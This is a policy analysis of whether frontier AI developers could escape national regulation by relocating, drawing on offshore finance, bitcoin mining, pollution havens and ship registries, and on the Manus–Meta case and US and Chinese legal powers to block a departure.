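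A second round in 2020–21, with about 5,400 approaches, found no improvement. The share of e-mails that led to an offer without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and the share that led to a request for any identification fell from about 20% to 15%. The researchers caution that the two groups of agents differed, because some firms had closed and a more thorough search had found others. The small rise in offers without identification may not reflect a real change, but a decade of new rules should have produced a clear fall.

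The same team then registered 12 real shell companies in places including the British Virgin Islands, Delaware, Pakistan and New Zealand, and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for corporate accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Requests that carried a higher risk of terrorist financing were refused or ignored more often, but risk otherwise made almost no difference to whether a bank would open an account. About a third of the replies requesting documents did not specify that these had to identify the beneficial owner, so any representative's papers would have been enough.

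Banks were just as indifferent to reward, treating a company with $500,000 in annual revenue much like one with $30 million. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) conclude that banks may follow fixed routines, whoever is asking. If they are right, much enabling is negligent rather than complicit, and raising fines may do less than changing the routine, for example by adopting a standard form that requires the owner's passport.

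### How wealth managers work

Wealth managers combine the separate services. They choose the countries that will host the trust and the company, hire agents to do the paperwork, and change the arrangement when laws or family circumstances change. They are hard to study because they sell discretion, so the sociologist Brooke Harrington trained as a wealth manager to study them, as Mindscape's *Brooke Harrington on Offshore Wealth as a Complex System* explains.

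Harrington found that very rich clients often distrust even the advisers who most need to know where the money is. Clients from countries with corrupt officials and unreliable courts are the most guarded. They usually rely on a handful of people, whom they choose through recommendations from family and friends rather than by comparing firms. The relationship can become almost familial. Such an adviser is hard to replace because a successor needs both the expertise and the client's trust.

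Harrington and three colleagues later tested these findings in *Complex systems of secrecy* (Chang et al., 2023), using ICIJ's public database, which draws on several large leaks from offshore firms. They selected 79,458 clients from Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States and traced them through offshore companies and trusts to the 5,711 intermediaries who had set these up. A few intermediaries had enormous numbers of clients, but most had few.

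For each of the four places, the researchers deleted the three busiest intermediaries from the network one at a time, along with any client who had no other intermediary. After each deletion, they measured how many clients remained and how well connected those clients were. One measure counts the pairs of clients still linked by a chain of shared intermediaries. If 100 connected clients split into two groups of 50, for example, the number of linked pairs falls by about half, from 4,950 to 2,450.

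The Russian and Chinese networks collapsed after one or two deletions, while the American and Hong Kong networks barely changed. Chang and colleagues also looked at 26 Russian oligarchs who were sanctioned after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Markom Management, a small London firm, was linked to six of them although it had only 369 clients in the data. The Bermuda office of Appleby, a large offshore law firm, had 72,316 clients and was linked to only two. The researchers suggest that big firms avoid risky clients to protect their reputations, and that small ones charge more to accept them. They conclude that governments should consider sanctioning wealth managers as well as, or instead of, their clients.

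The collapse partly results from how the researchers set up the test. By their count the average client has only 1.04 intermediaries, so deleting a busy intermediary removes many clients from the network. In reality those clients would still own their assets and could look for another intermediary, which the model does not allow. The data could also exaggerate the concentration, because leaks come from particular firms and a client's other advisers are missing if their files never leaked. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the records are fragmentary and that it is hard to tell how representative they are.

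They respond to the problem of replacement by arguing that wealth managers, unlike agents who do paperwork, are not easy to replace. They also cite an earlier US ban on serving Iranian officials, which has been credited with helping to bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement. But the explanation they quote for its effect is that Iran's leaders could not reach their foreign currency abroad, and losing access to a country's reserves is very different from losing a private adviser.

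### What happened when Mossack Fonseca closed

Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that sold shell companies, is a real example of a large intermediary that disappeared. In April 2016, ICIJ and more than 100 media partners began publishing the Panama Papers, a series of stories based on 11.5 million documents that someone had copied from the firm. By the end of the year, governments and companies in 79 countries had opened 150 inquiries, audits or investigations. A single theft exposed so many companies because one firm kept all their records.

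A second leak showed that two months after discovering the theft, Mossack Fonseca could not identify the owners of more than 70% of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or of 75% of its 10,500 in Panama, according to ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*. The firm rarely dealt with owners directly. Bankers, lawyers and accountants ordered the companies for them, and Mossack Fonseca relied on some of these intermediaries to vouch for the owners, so each firm in the chain could leave the checking to another. When Mossack Fonseca finally asked for details, a Swiss adviser who acted for 80 companies replied that the client had disappeared. Mossack Fonseca's lawyer said that the firm's clients were the professionals, not the end-users, and that it "always" knew what the law required it to know about owners.

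Mossack Fonseca closed in 2018. Prosecutors in Panama had charged its founders with money laundering. The founders denied wrongdoing, and in June 2024 a court acquitted Jürgen Mossack and 27 other defendants.

Many of Mossack Fonseca's client companies continued after it closed. The Miami Herald's *Panama Papers put one company out of business* reports that more than 700 applied to move to Trident Trust, another provider, whose staff called the influx the "MossFon Project". Hundreds more went elsewhere. Mossack Fonseca was slow to release its customers, so Trident used a provision in British Virgin Islands law that let a local lawyer file the change of agent without Mossack Fonseca's involvement. Mossack Fonseca also renamed its business in Samoa and passed clients in Panama to a firm that hired some of Mossack Fonseca's employees. According to ICIJ's *Panama Papers law firm outsourced offshore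 deals to accountant in India*, *The Indian Express* later reported that Mossack Fonseca had handed offshore work to companies tied to an accountant in India.

These transfers show that clients can move, but not that nearly all of them did. The 700 applications equal about 2.5% of the companies that Mossack Fonseca had in the British Virgin Islands. The *Herald* learned of the applications from a leak of files from 14 providers, so other transfers may have gone unseen, and some owners may have closed their companies instead of moving them. Some applicants also faced new questions from Trident's compliance staff, who flagged them and asked for police certificates or bank references. Trident says that it is regulated wherever it operates, is committed to following the rules and cooperates with the authorities.

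The case fits the distinction that Chang and colleagues draw, since Mossack Fonseca mostly sold companies in bulk and other agents could do the same. It does not show what would happen if a Russian oligarch lost a trusted wealth manager. For AI rules, the easily replaced services may matter more. A company that wants to conceal who is renting advanced chips needs an entity, a nominee and a bank account, and thousands of agents sell these. It has less need for a long-trusted adviser. Closing one agent would therefore do little to stop it, but requiring every agent and bank to carry out a check could do more.

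Even the advisers who are hardest to replace can move. After New Zealand required foreign trusts to disclose who was behind them, their number fell from 11,671 to 2,965 in three years, but the OECD does not say how many reappeared in other countries. John Heathershaw and Ricardo Soares de Oliveira, who study professional enablers, argue that stricter rules and closer scrutiny in London and Switzerland have pushed sensitive business towards Dubai, Singapore and Hong Kong. A rich African client told Soares de Oliveira in 2017 that an executive who had long served him from London now said, "Come meet us in Dubai." The two researchers also cite reports of Swiss family offices, which manage rich families' money, moving to the United Arab Emirates. They admit that nobody has measured the shift exactly and that much of the business in these centres is legal. But an adviser who moves to Dubai can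 keep their expertise and the client's trust, so sanctions or stricter rules in one country may only change where adviser and client do business.

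## What a frontier AI developer would have to move

A frontier developer has much more to move than a wealth manager does. It needs a legal entity, money, chips, buildings with electricity, staff, model weights and customers. Some of these can cross a border in minutes, but others cannot cross at all. The table gives rough judgements of how each would move if a developer tried to leave its home state.

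| What moves | Speed | Cost | Visibility to the home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Days for a subsidiary, months for the ultimate parent | Low | Low for a subsidiary, high for the parent |
| Money | Days | Low | High for large sums |
| Model weights | Minutes to hours | Almost none | Very low |
| Staff | Months to years | High | High |
| Chips | Weeks to months | High | High, unless someone disguises the destination |
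| Power and buildings | Cannot move; replacements take years | Very high | Very high |
| Customers | Stay where they are | The revenue from any who can no longer buy | High |

An ultimate parent company can change its legal home without moving its factories or engineers. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* gives the example of Tesla and SpaceX, which switched their incorporation from Delaware to Texas. But both stayed inside the United States, and a government may have the power to stop a parent company from leaving the country.

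Weights are the easiest part of the business to move. If a model's weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, they fit on a one-terabyte drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer them in less than 15 minutes. The transfer makes a copy and leaves the original in place.

Chips are harder to move, partly because some leading developers do not own the ones they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists OpenAI's main suppliers as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's as Amazon and Google. All five are American, and a developer that wanted to move its rented chips abroad would first have to persuade its suppliers.

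But a growing developer can leave its old chips where they are and put new ones somewhere else. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured by the electricity it can draw, rose from about 0.6 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW a year later, so at least two-thirds of it was less than a year old. If OpenAI had put all the growth abroad, most of its compute would have been outside the United States within a year, without anyone shipping a used chip. Compute is therefore more mobile than it appears in the table, if buildings and electricity are available abroad.

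Where engineers want to live may also constrain companies less in future. Inference Magazine argues that as AI agents do more of the work, a larger share of a company's labour will be able to "hop between datacentres", giving the company more choice of jurisdiction. It expects companies to choose places with plentiful compute, cheap electricity and favourable regulation. If so, a developer would depend more on power and buildings, which are the hardest things to move.

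### When moving pays

A simple rule can illustrate the choice. Moving pays if

S > M + R + p × L

S is the amount the company saves each year by escaping its home state's rules. M is the cost of moving, spread over the years the company expects to benefit, and R is the revenue it loses each year. The last term multiplies the chance that a government blocks the arrangement in any year (p) by the loss if it does (L).

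The numbers below are invented. The first company is the software firm that saved $70 million a year in tax by paying a $350 million royalty to its own subsidiary in a tax haven. The second is a frontier developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that wants to escape safety rules costing it $500 million a year.

| $ million a year | Software firm shifting profit | Frontier developer leaving |
|---|---|---|
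| Saving | 70 | 500 |
| Cost of moving | 3 | 2,000 |
| Revenue lost | 0 | 2,000 |
| Chance of being blocked × loss | 10% × 150 = 15 | 20% × 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Total cost | 18 | 6,000 |
| Result | Gains 52 | Loses 5,500 |

The software firm pays $20 million upfront for legal advice and tax on the transfer, or $2 million a year spread over ten years. Running the subsidiary adds another $1 million a year. The firm's customers notice no change. If the tax authority wins a dispute, the firm owes $150 million in back taxes and penalties.

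The developer spends $10 billion, or $2 billion a year over five years, on breaking leases, preparing new data centres and relocating staff. It also loses a tenth of its revenue. Counting lost revenue rather than lost profit overstates the loss, since the developer no longer pays to serve those customers. But the move would lose money even if the developer kept all its revenue and no government could block it, because the moving cost alone is four times the saving.

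The answers differ because the software firm moves only a legal title, while the developer has to replace physical equipment and disrupt its business. A developer that only transferred ownership of its model to a subsidiary would be in much the same position as the software firm.

A severe enough rule could make leaving worthwhile. Suppose the home state banned training any larger model, and the developer thought the ban would cost it $8 billion a year. Leaving would be cheaper, since its total cost is $6 billion. However, a government that considers larger models dangerous enough to ban would probably also try harder to stop their developer from leaving. If the chance of being blocked rose from 20% to 50%, the total cost of leaving would be $9 billion and the developer would stay.

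### Where AI compute is now

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The October 2026 estimate relies on customs records and leaves about 18% for all other countries.

Planned data centres would not spread compute much more widely across countries. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of AI data centres and their documented expansion plans. They estimate that the world had 13.8 GW of capacity in 2024, of which 9.2 GW (67%) was in the United States. By 2030 they expect 48.5 GW, with 35.3 GW (73%) in the United States, followed by China with 2.5 GW and the United Kingdom with 1.4 GW. The ten countries with the most capacity would together have 93%.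 The inventory depends on public documents, which may explain why China's share in 2030 is only about half of Epoch's estimate of its current share.

A data centre's location is only one way to decide which country controls it. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, distinguishes three levels of control: the country the data centre is in, the nationality of the company that owns it, and the nationality of the company that supplies its chips. They counted nine leading cloud companies' cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. Those regions were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

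The EU had 27 of these regions, the United States 26 and China 22. A cloud region can be of any size, so the count shows where customers can rent AI chips but gives little indication of how many are available. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met the stricter test of having data centres at home run by domestic companies.

Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of them, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as involving AI, the American share of investment was 56%.

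Richardson and colleagues call these companies jurisdictional hooks, because a government can regulate its own companies wherever they operate. Their figures are rough because they end in 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for computing power. No operator could be identified for 36% of the investment, so the American share could be considerably higher. Even so, the figures show that little compute is beyond the reach of both the United States and China. If American companies operate about half of the 18% that is in neither country, only about 9% of the world's AI compute is in a third country and run by a non-American company.

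### What a host would need

A jurisdiction needs far more electricity to host a frontier AI developer than to host its profits. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would supply about 1.5 million average American homes, while Bermuda, Jersey and the Cayman Islands together have fewer than 300,000 people. That 1.9 GW is also more than Xie and colleagues expect the United Kingdom to have for AI in 2030. In their inventory, only the United States and China would have enough capacity by then to host OpenAI at its 2025 size.

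New power lines can take four to eight years to build in advanced economies, but gas turbines can be installed within weeks, and developers in a hurry already generate power on site. Xie and colleagues expect on-site generation to supply 20% of the electricity for American AI data centres by 2030. Developers could do the same in a host country with plenty of gas, so a weak grid need not rule that country out.

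The host would also need chips. Epoch estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. The US think tank CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, so a new host would have to outbid existing customers as well as obtain any export licences. Chips are a constraint even for China, which has ample electricity and engineers. Epoch estimates that a large Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

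A developer would also have to finance its compute in the new country. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The host country would not have to provide all of this money itself, but lenders and suppliers would have to trust it with equipment worth tens of billions of dollars.

Even the EU would struggle to catch up. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the EU's wish to build data centres became more urgent in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models. A proposed EU law aims to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years, but OpenAI tripled its own in 2025 alone. Nolan cites high energy costs, regulation and a lack of capital as obstacles.

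Other places have the natural resources that data centres need. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models moving data centres to where energy and land are plentiful and serving users over networks. In the model, most of the relocated capacity goes to Canada, the Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula and Latin America. But *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that institutions and network connections, not just energy, attract AI data centres. Canada and the Nordic countries offer all three, but they are not known for lax regulation.

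### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for an industry moving its computers to escape a rule. Miners run specialised machines that compete to solve a numerical puzzle, and the winner of each round earns new bitcoins. In September 2019 China had 75.5% of the network's computing power. According to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021), its share had fallen to 46% by April 2021, before the government banned mining in June.

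The network's total computing power fell to 57 exahashes per second on 27 June 2021 (an exahash is a quintillion guesses at the puzzle). According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it had reached 194 by 21 December, almost its level before the ban. Computing power in the United States rose from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 the following January. Many miners were already used to moving, having spent the dry season in Xinjiang and the rainy season in Sichuan, where hydropower was then cheap. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61% during the rainy season.

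Kazakhstan's share of the network rose from 1.4% in September 2019 to 18.1% in August 2021. The country then had power cuts and a week-long internet shutdown, and the government raised taxes on miners and began to crack down on unregistered ones. By January 2022 its share had fallen to 13.2%. The United States, which gained most, offered cheap electricity and space in existing facilities, and some states had passed favourable laws.

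Some Bitcoin mining stayed in China. The country's reported share of the network was 34.3% in June 2021, zero in July and August, and 22.3% in September, as CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) points out. Nobody could have built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which locates miners by their internet connections, thinks it likely that many had carried on in secret and made their machines appear to be abroad. In the third quarter of 2026 China still had 12.2% of the network, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026). TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) reports that mining in China moved off the public grid, and that industry sources often mention Xinjiang as the location.

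The decision rule explains why so many miners left. The ban threatened their entire income, so the saving from moving was as large as it could be. They lost no revenue by moving, because the network pays the same reward everywhere, and China was not trying to keep them. Frontier developers, however, have customers who may not follow and a home government that may want them to stay.

Cryptocurrency miners can also hide more easily than frontier AI developers. Each mining machine works on its own, so an owner can scatter a few hundred among sheds and small power plants. Frontier training needs many thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, which requires large sites with conspicuous power supplies. Smaller AI projects, particularly those that only run an existing model, are more like mining.

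### Polluting industries

Economists have long asked whether strict environmental rules drive dirty industries to "pollution havens" with weaker rules. Many early studies found little effect. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2003) tested possible reasons using US trade data. For most industries, the cost of reducing pollution was a small part of total costs and had no clear relationship with trade. Industries where this cost was highest also tended to be the least able to move, so averaging all industries together hid the effect on those that were both heavily polluting and mobile, or "footloose". In those industries, stricter rules were associated with more imports.

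Environmental regulation can have a substantial effect on trade. In *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, Levinson and Taylor studied US trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1986. They found that net imports rose most in the industries whose pollution control costs had risen most. In the average industry, rising regulatory costs accounted for about 10% of the growth in trade. *Pollution Havens* (2022) lists several other studies with similar findings for the United States, but notes that they do not examine where foreign production or pollution increases as a result.

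Frontier training has both features that kept most industries in place. Its equipment is hard to relocate, and complying with current safety rules probably costs little compared with a compute bill of tens of billions of dollars. A small company that adapts an open-weight model can move much more easily. Nussbaum's election-influence firm, which licenses its algorithm and leases its servers, is one example. An average across all AI companies could therefore show very little movement even if the companies that most wanted to escape a rule were leaving.

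### Ships and their flags

Every merchant ship needs a flag, the nationality it gets by registering in a country. Open registers accept ships with foreign owners, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". The ten largest open registers hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Liberia alone has 18%. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets at the start of 2026. But only 789 ships flew the Greek flag, compared with about 5,400 under Liberia's.

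Reflagging a ship moves hardly anything, which counts against Nussbaum's expectation that digital assets will go offshore more easily than ships. The ship keeps its crew, route and customers, and ports around the world accept the new flag. Under the decision rule, the cost of moving is a registration fee and some paperwork, and the owner loses no revenue. The size of the ship doesn't matter because the ship doesn't have to go to Liberia. A developer that registers a subsidiary abroad does something similar, but it benefits only if the countries where it operates let the foreign registration decide which rules apply.

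Ports inspect foreign ships themselves rather than relying only on the flag state, and they can detain unsafe ones. This gives open registers a reason to maintain standards. In the 2025–26 ratings by the International Chamber of Shipping, the five largest open registers each had at most one negative mark on 19 criteria, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The Chamber represents shipowners, so it is not neutral, but its criteria include port inspection results. Some owners avoid even these registers. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) describes work on international guidelines meant partly to address fraudulent registration.

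### Places that might become AI havens

The traditional tax havens have few AI rules, but they do not seem to be advertising that. Two lawyers at the offshore law firm Harneys write in Cayman Finance's *The use and regulation of artificial intelligence offshore* that they know of no offshore jurisdiction with comprehensive AI regulation. The Cayman Islands government aims to have a draft framework by mid-2027. Bermuda's financial regulator published a discussion paper on responsible AI in finance in 2025, and Jersey has no AI-specific law. The lawyers expect the EU's AI Act to influence what these places eventually adopt.

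Anguilla, another British territory in the Caribbean, already makes money from AI without hosting any large data centres. It controls internet addresses ending in ".ai", which companies can use anywhere, much like a ship's registration. Selling them brought in $39 million in 2024, nearly a quarter of the island's revenue.

The Gulf states are more plausible hosts for actual computing because they have energy, land and capital. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, but most of it was still a plan, with the first 0.2 GW due in 2026. In the inventory by Xie and colleagues, no country except the United States and China has more than 1.4 GW in 2030, so they expect less than a third of the campus's planned capacity to be running by then. They may have missed some Gulf projects, as they probably did in China. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI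 warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could also disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

The Abu Dhabi campus would do little to help a developer avoid American rules, because it depends on American chips, which need export licences, and on American partners, including OpenAI and Oracle. Governments that want data centres also tend to talk about gaining control over AI rather than about light regulation. Tech Policy Press reports that Nvidia and the big cloud companies have responded by selling "sovereignty as a service" to countries from Denmark to New Zealand.

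A data embassy is a data centre in one country that holds another country's data under special legal protection. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia has kept copies of important government records in a data embassy in Luxembourg so that the state could keep functioning after an attack. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed extending the idea with a draft law under which some data centres in the kingdom would operate under a foreign state's law. This is nearly the opposite of a haven, because the foreign state's rules would still apply to data moved to the kingdom. It could still help a developer if the host country let the developer choose a foreign state with weak rules.

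Special economic zones can offer a company more freedom. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, let businesses adopt the regulations of a country they chose or propose their own. Honduras repealed the law behind such zones in 2022, and its Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera's investors are seeking nearly $11 billion in compensation through international arbitration. A company that had built a data centre there would have faced the same problem as the bitcoin miners in Kazakhstan, with much more expensive equipment at stake.

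Data centres at sea exist on a small scale. Microsoft placed 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands in 2018 and retrieved them two years later, and a Chinese company has installed commercial modules off Hainan. Both projects were placed close to shore, where the coastal state's law applies. On the high seas, a floating data centre would generally come under the law of its flag state, so its owner could register it in Liberia or Panama. But it would still need chips, a power supply and a fast connection to customers on land, all of which other governments could restrict.

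Data centres in orbit are at an earlier stage. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip, and Google announced plans for two test satellites by early 2027. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it, and governments must authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. A developer could look for a permissive state in which to register its satellites, as shipowners do for their ships, but an American company would still need its own government's permission to launch.

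## Moving the company, and the home government's power to stop it

Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, had much less to move than a frontier developer. Its software coordinates several AI models to plan and carry out tasks, and it had 105 employees at the end of 2025. Manus moved from China to Singapore, but the Chinese government later undid its sale to an American company. The US government also has broad powers it could use against a departing developer, though no leading American developer has yet tried to leave.

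### Manus goes to Singapore

Chambers' *Offshore shell onshore roots jurisdiction in the Meta Manus transaction*, an analysis from a Chinese disputes lawyer's perspective, traces Manus to a Beijing company founded in April 2022, whose engineers developed the early version. A Singapore company followed in about 2023. Manus released its agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. In mid-2025 it moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. On 29 December it announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which the press estimated at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

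Formally, Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean one, but China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal under its rules on technology exports, data transfers and investment. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised two Manus executives not to leave China for the time being, though the ministry said it was not aware of this. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. Its statement was one line long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

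The two businesses had already begun to merge, so separating them took months. From the beginning of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems (The Business Times, *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, 2026). Early investors, including the Chinese internet company Tencent, then planned to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and would delete data that certain users had generated since the day of the sale (AsiaOne, *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds*, 2026). By early September the original founders were back in charge (TechNode, *Manus resumes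 independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026). Chambers doubts that the deal can be completely undone, because it is easier to return shares than to separate shared data or merged teams.

China blocked Manus's sale to Meta, but it had issued no public order against the company's move to Singapore, where Manus had operated for about six months before joining Meta. The case is therefore strong evidence that a home state can stop a relocated company from selling itself to a foreign rival, but weaker evidence that it can stop a company from relocating. The difference may matter little to many founders, since the chance of a sale to a rich foreign buyer is one of the main reasons to leave.

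Singapore did not try to protect the company. In July its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that China's intervention had broken no local law. Chee added that the home country's government, not Singapore, decides whether a technology company may relocate to Singapore, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). Singapore is one of the world's largest destinations for shifted corporate profits, so it is not hostile to foreign companies looking for a better legal home. But a host country has much more reason to compete for the profits of a large power's companies than to quarrel with that power over one AI company. Chee said that Singapore respects the national security concerns of both China and the United States, so an American developer could probably expect the same answer.

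### The law China used

China acted under its rules for security reviews of foreign investment, which took effect in 2021. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that these rules cover direct and indirect investment in China. A foreign investor has to file before taking control of a business in fields such as key technologies or important internet services. Control includes the ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even with less than half of its shares. Officials have 15 working days for a preliminary review, 30 for a general one and 60 for a special one, which they can extend. They may clear a deal, attach conditions or prohibit it, and if the deal is already complete, they can order the parties to restore the earlier situation. The decision is final, and the companies cannot challenge it in court.

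The commission has not explained how these rules reached a Singapore company. Chambers suggests the reasoning was that Meta's purchase was an indirect investment in a Chinese project, because research on Manus began at a Chinese company in China and the same team took the same product abroad. The analysis relies partly on the wording of the decision, which it translates as prohibiting the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project" rather than of shares in a particular company. This wording is weak evidence, because Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) has "the Manus acquisition project", which could simply mean the deal.

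Zhou reaches a similar conclusion without relying on that phrase. Chinese regulators give more weight to where a company developed its technology, where its key people and data come from and where it does business than to its holding company's address. On either reading, a company cannot count on escaping Chinese review by registering in Singapore. It remains unclear how much connection with China is enough to bring a company under review. Manus was an easy case because its move was recent and its founders, engineers and early research all came from China. A company that Chinese founders had started abroad, with no Chinese subsidiary, would be a harder case.

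Beijing had never publicly used its foreign investment security review before, and it chose the review over antitrust law and export controls, as Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* notes. Zhou thinks the deal probably raised export-control problems too. But according to Chambers, the most relevant entry in China's export catalogue covered technologies such as speech recognition and AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages, and no public evidence shows that Manus's technology was. A security review let the government block the deal without having to show that the catalogue applied.

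The United States has also treated a company's registered address as less important than where it operates. ByteDance, which owned TikTok, is legally based in the Cayman Islands but has important operations in China. A 2024 law required it to sell TikTok's American business or lose the American market, and in early 2026 it reduced its stake in that business to just under 20%. Congress published its reasons, however, and the Supreme Court heard the company's challenge before upholding the law. The American claim was also easier to justify because TikTok had about 170 million users in the country.

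### China's limits on technology leaving

On 16 October 2026 China published a draft that would fill much of the gap in its export catalogue by adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, which companies could still export if they followed the rules. The bans would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems.

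AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could therefore keep serving a customer in Brazil from a data centre in China, but might need permission to install the same model on a Brazilian server. Licensing would be simpler for open-source technology and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would be exempt.

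The main change for a start-up in Manus's position would be that the government could intervene when the company left instead of waiting for a foreign buyer, because moving restricted code and know-how to Singapore could itself count as an export. The consultation closed on 15 November. The final rules are pending, but companies have had to register certain technology transfers since the day the draft appeared.

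China's government presents these measures as limited. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country. But other measures point towards tighter control. Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. China's securities regulator is also discouraging companies from using offshore holding companies to list in Hong Kong, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*. If more Chinese start-ups keep a Chinese parent company, fewer will be able to present themselves as foreign when a buyer appears.

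### How Washington could stop a developer

Redwood Research argues that frontier developers probably cannot leave the United States, and its first reason is that their chips would be hard to move. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules on exports of sensitive goods, cover advanced AI chips. Carrying a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the owner keeps it, and the president can tighten the controls without asking Congress. Smuggling would not solve the problem, because smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would need millions, and the government knows where the large data centres are. Developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, would not have them to smuggle.

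The president could also obstruct a move under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows him to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A departing developer would almost certainly need such transactions, for instance to lease a foreign data centre or transfer its model to a foreign company. Violators can be imprisoned. Redwood thinks the threat of frontier AI slipping out of American control would probably qualify, because past interpretations have been broad. It doesn't think the recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs changes this, since tariffs are taxes and a ban on transactions is not.

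If the company got out anyway, it would lose its American investors and bank accounts. Nearly every large international bank would refuse its business to keep access to the United States, making it difficult to pay salaries. Chip manufacturers rely on American equipment and software, so the government could press them to stop supplying the company. Cloud providers, shipping firms and advisers that helped with the move would face penalties. In this case, the intermediaries who make it easy to move wealth offshore would help keep the company at home.

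All this depends on the president wanting to use these powers. Redwood compares the departure of a leading developer to Lockheed Martin, the weapons manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada, and expects officials of both parties to treat it as a national emergency. Moving to an allied country might not help the company. The United States has forced foreign banks to disclose Americans' holdings, and it used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. Blocking a departure is also legally easier than nationalising a company, which would need Congress's consent.

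### Weak points in the argument

The argument is weakest on model weights. Redwood writes that taking a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but the United States abolished its export-control category for weights in November 2026. The president could issue a new order, but a company that expected one might already have copied its weights to another country. It is also uncertain whether IEEPA covers weights. The act exempts "informational materials", and federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. No court has decided whether weights qualify.

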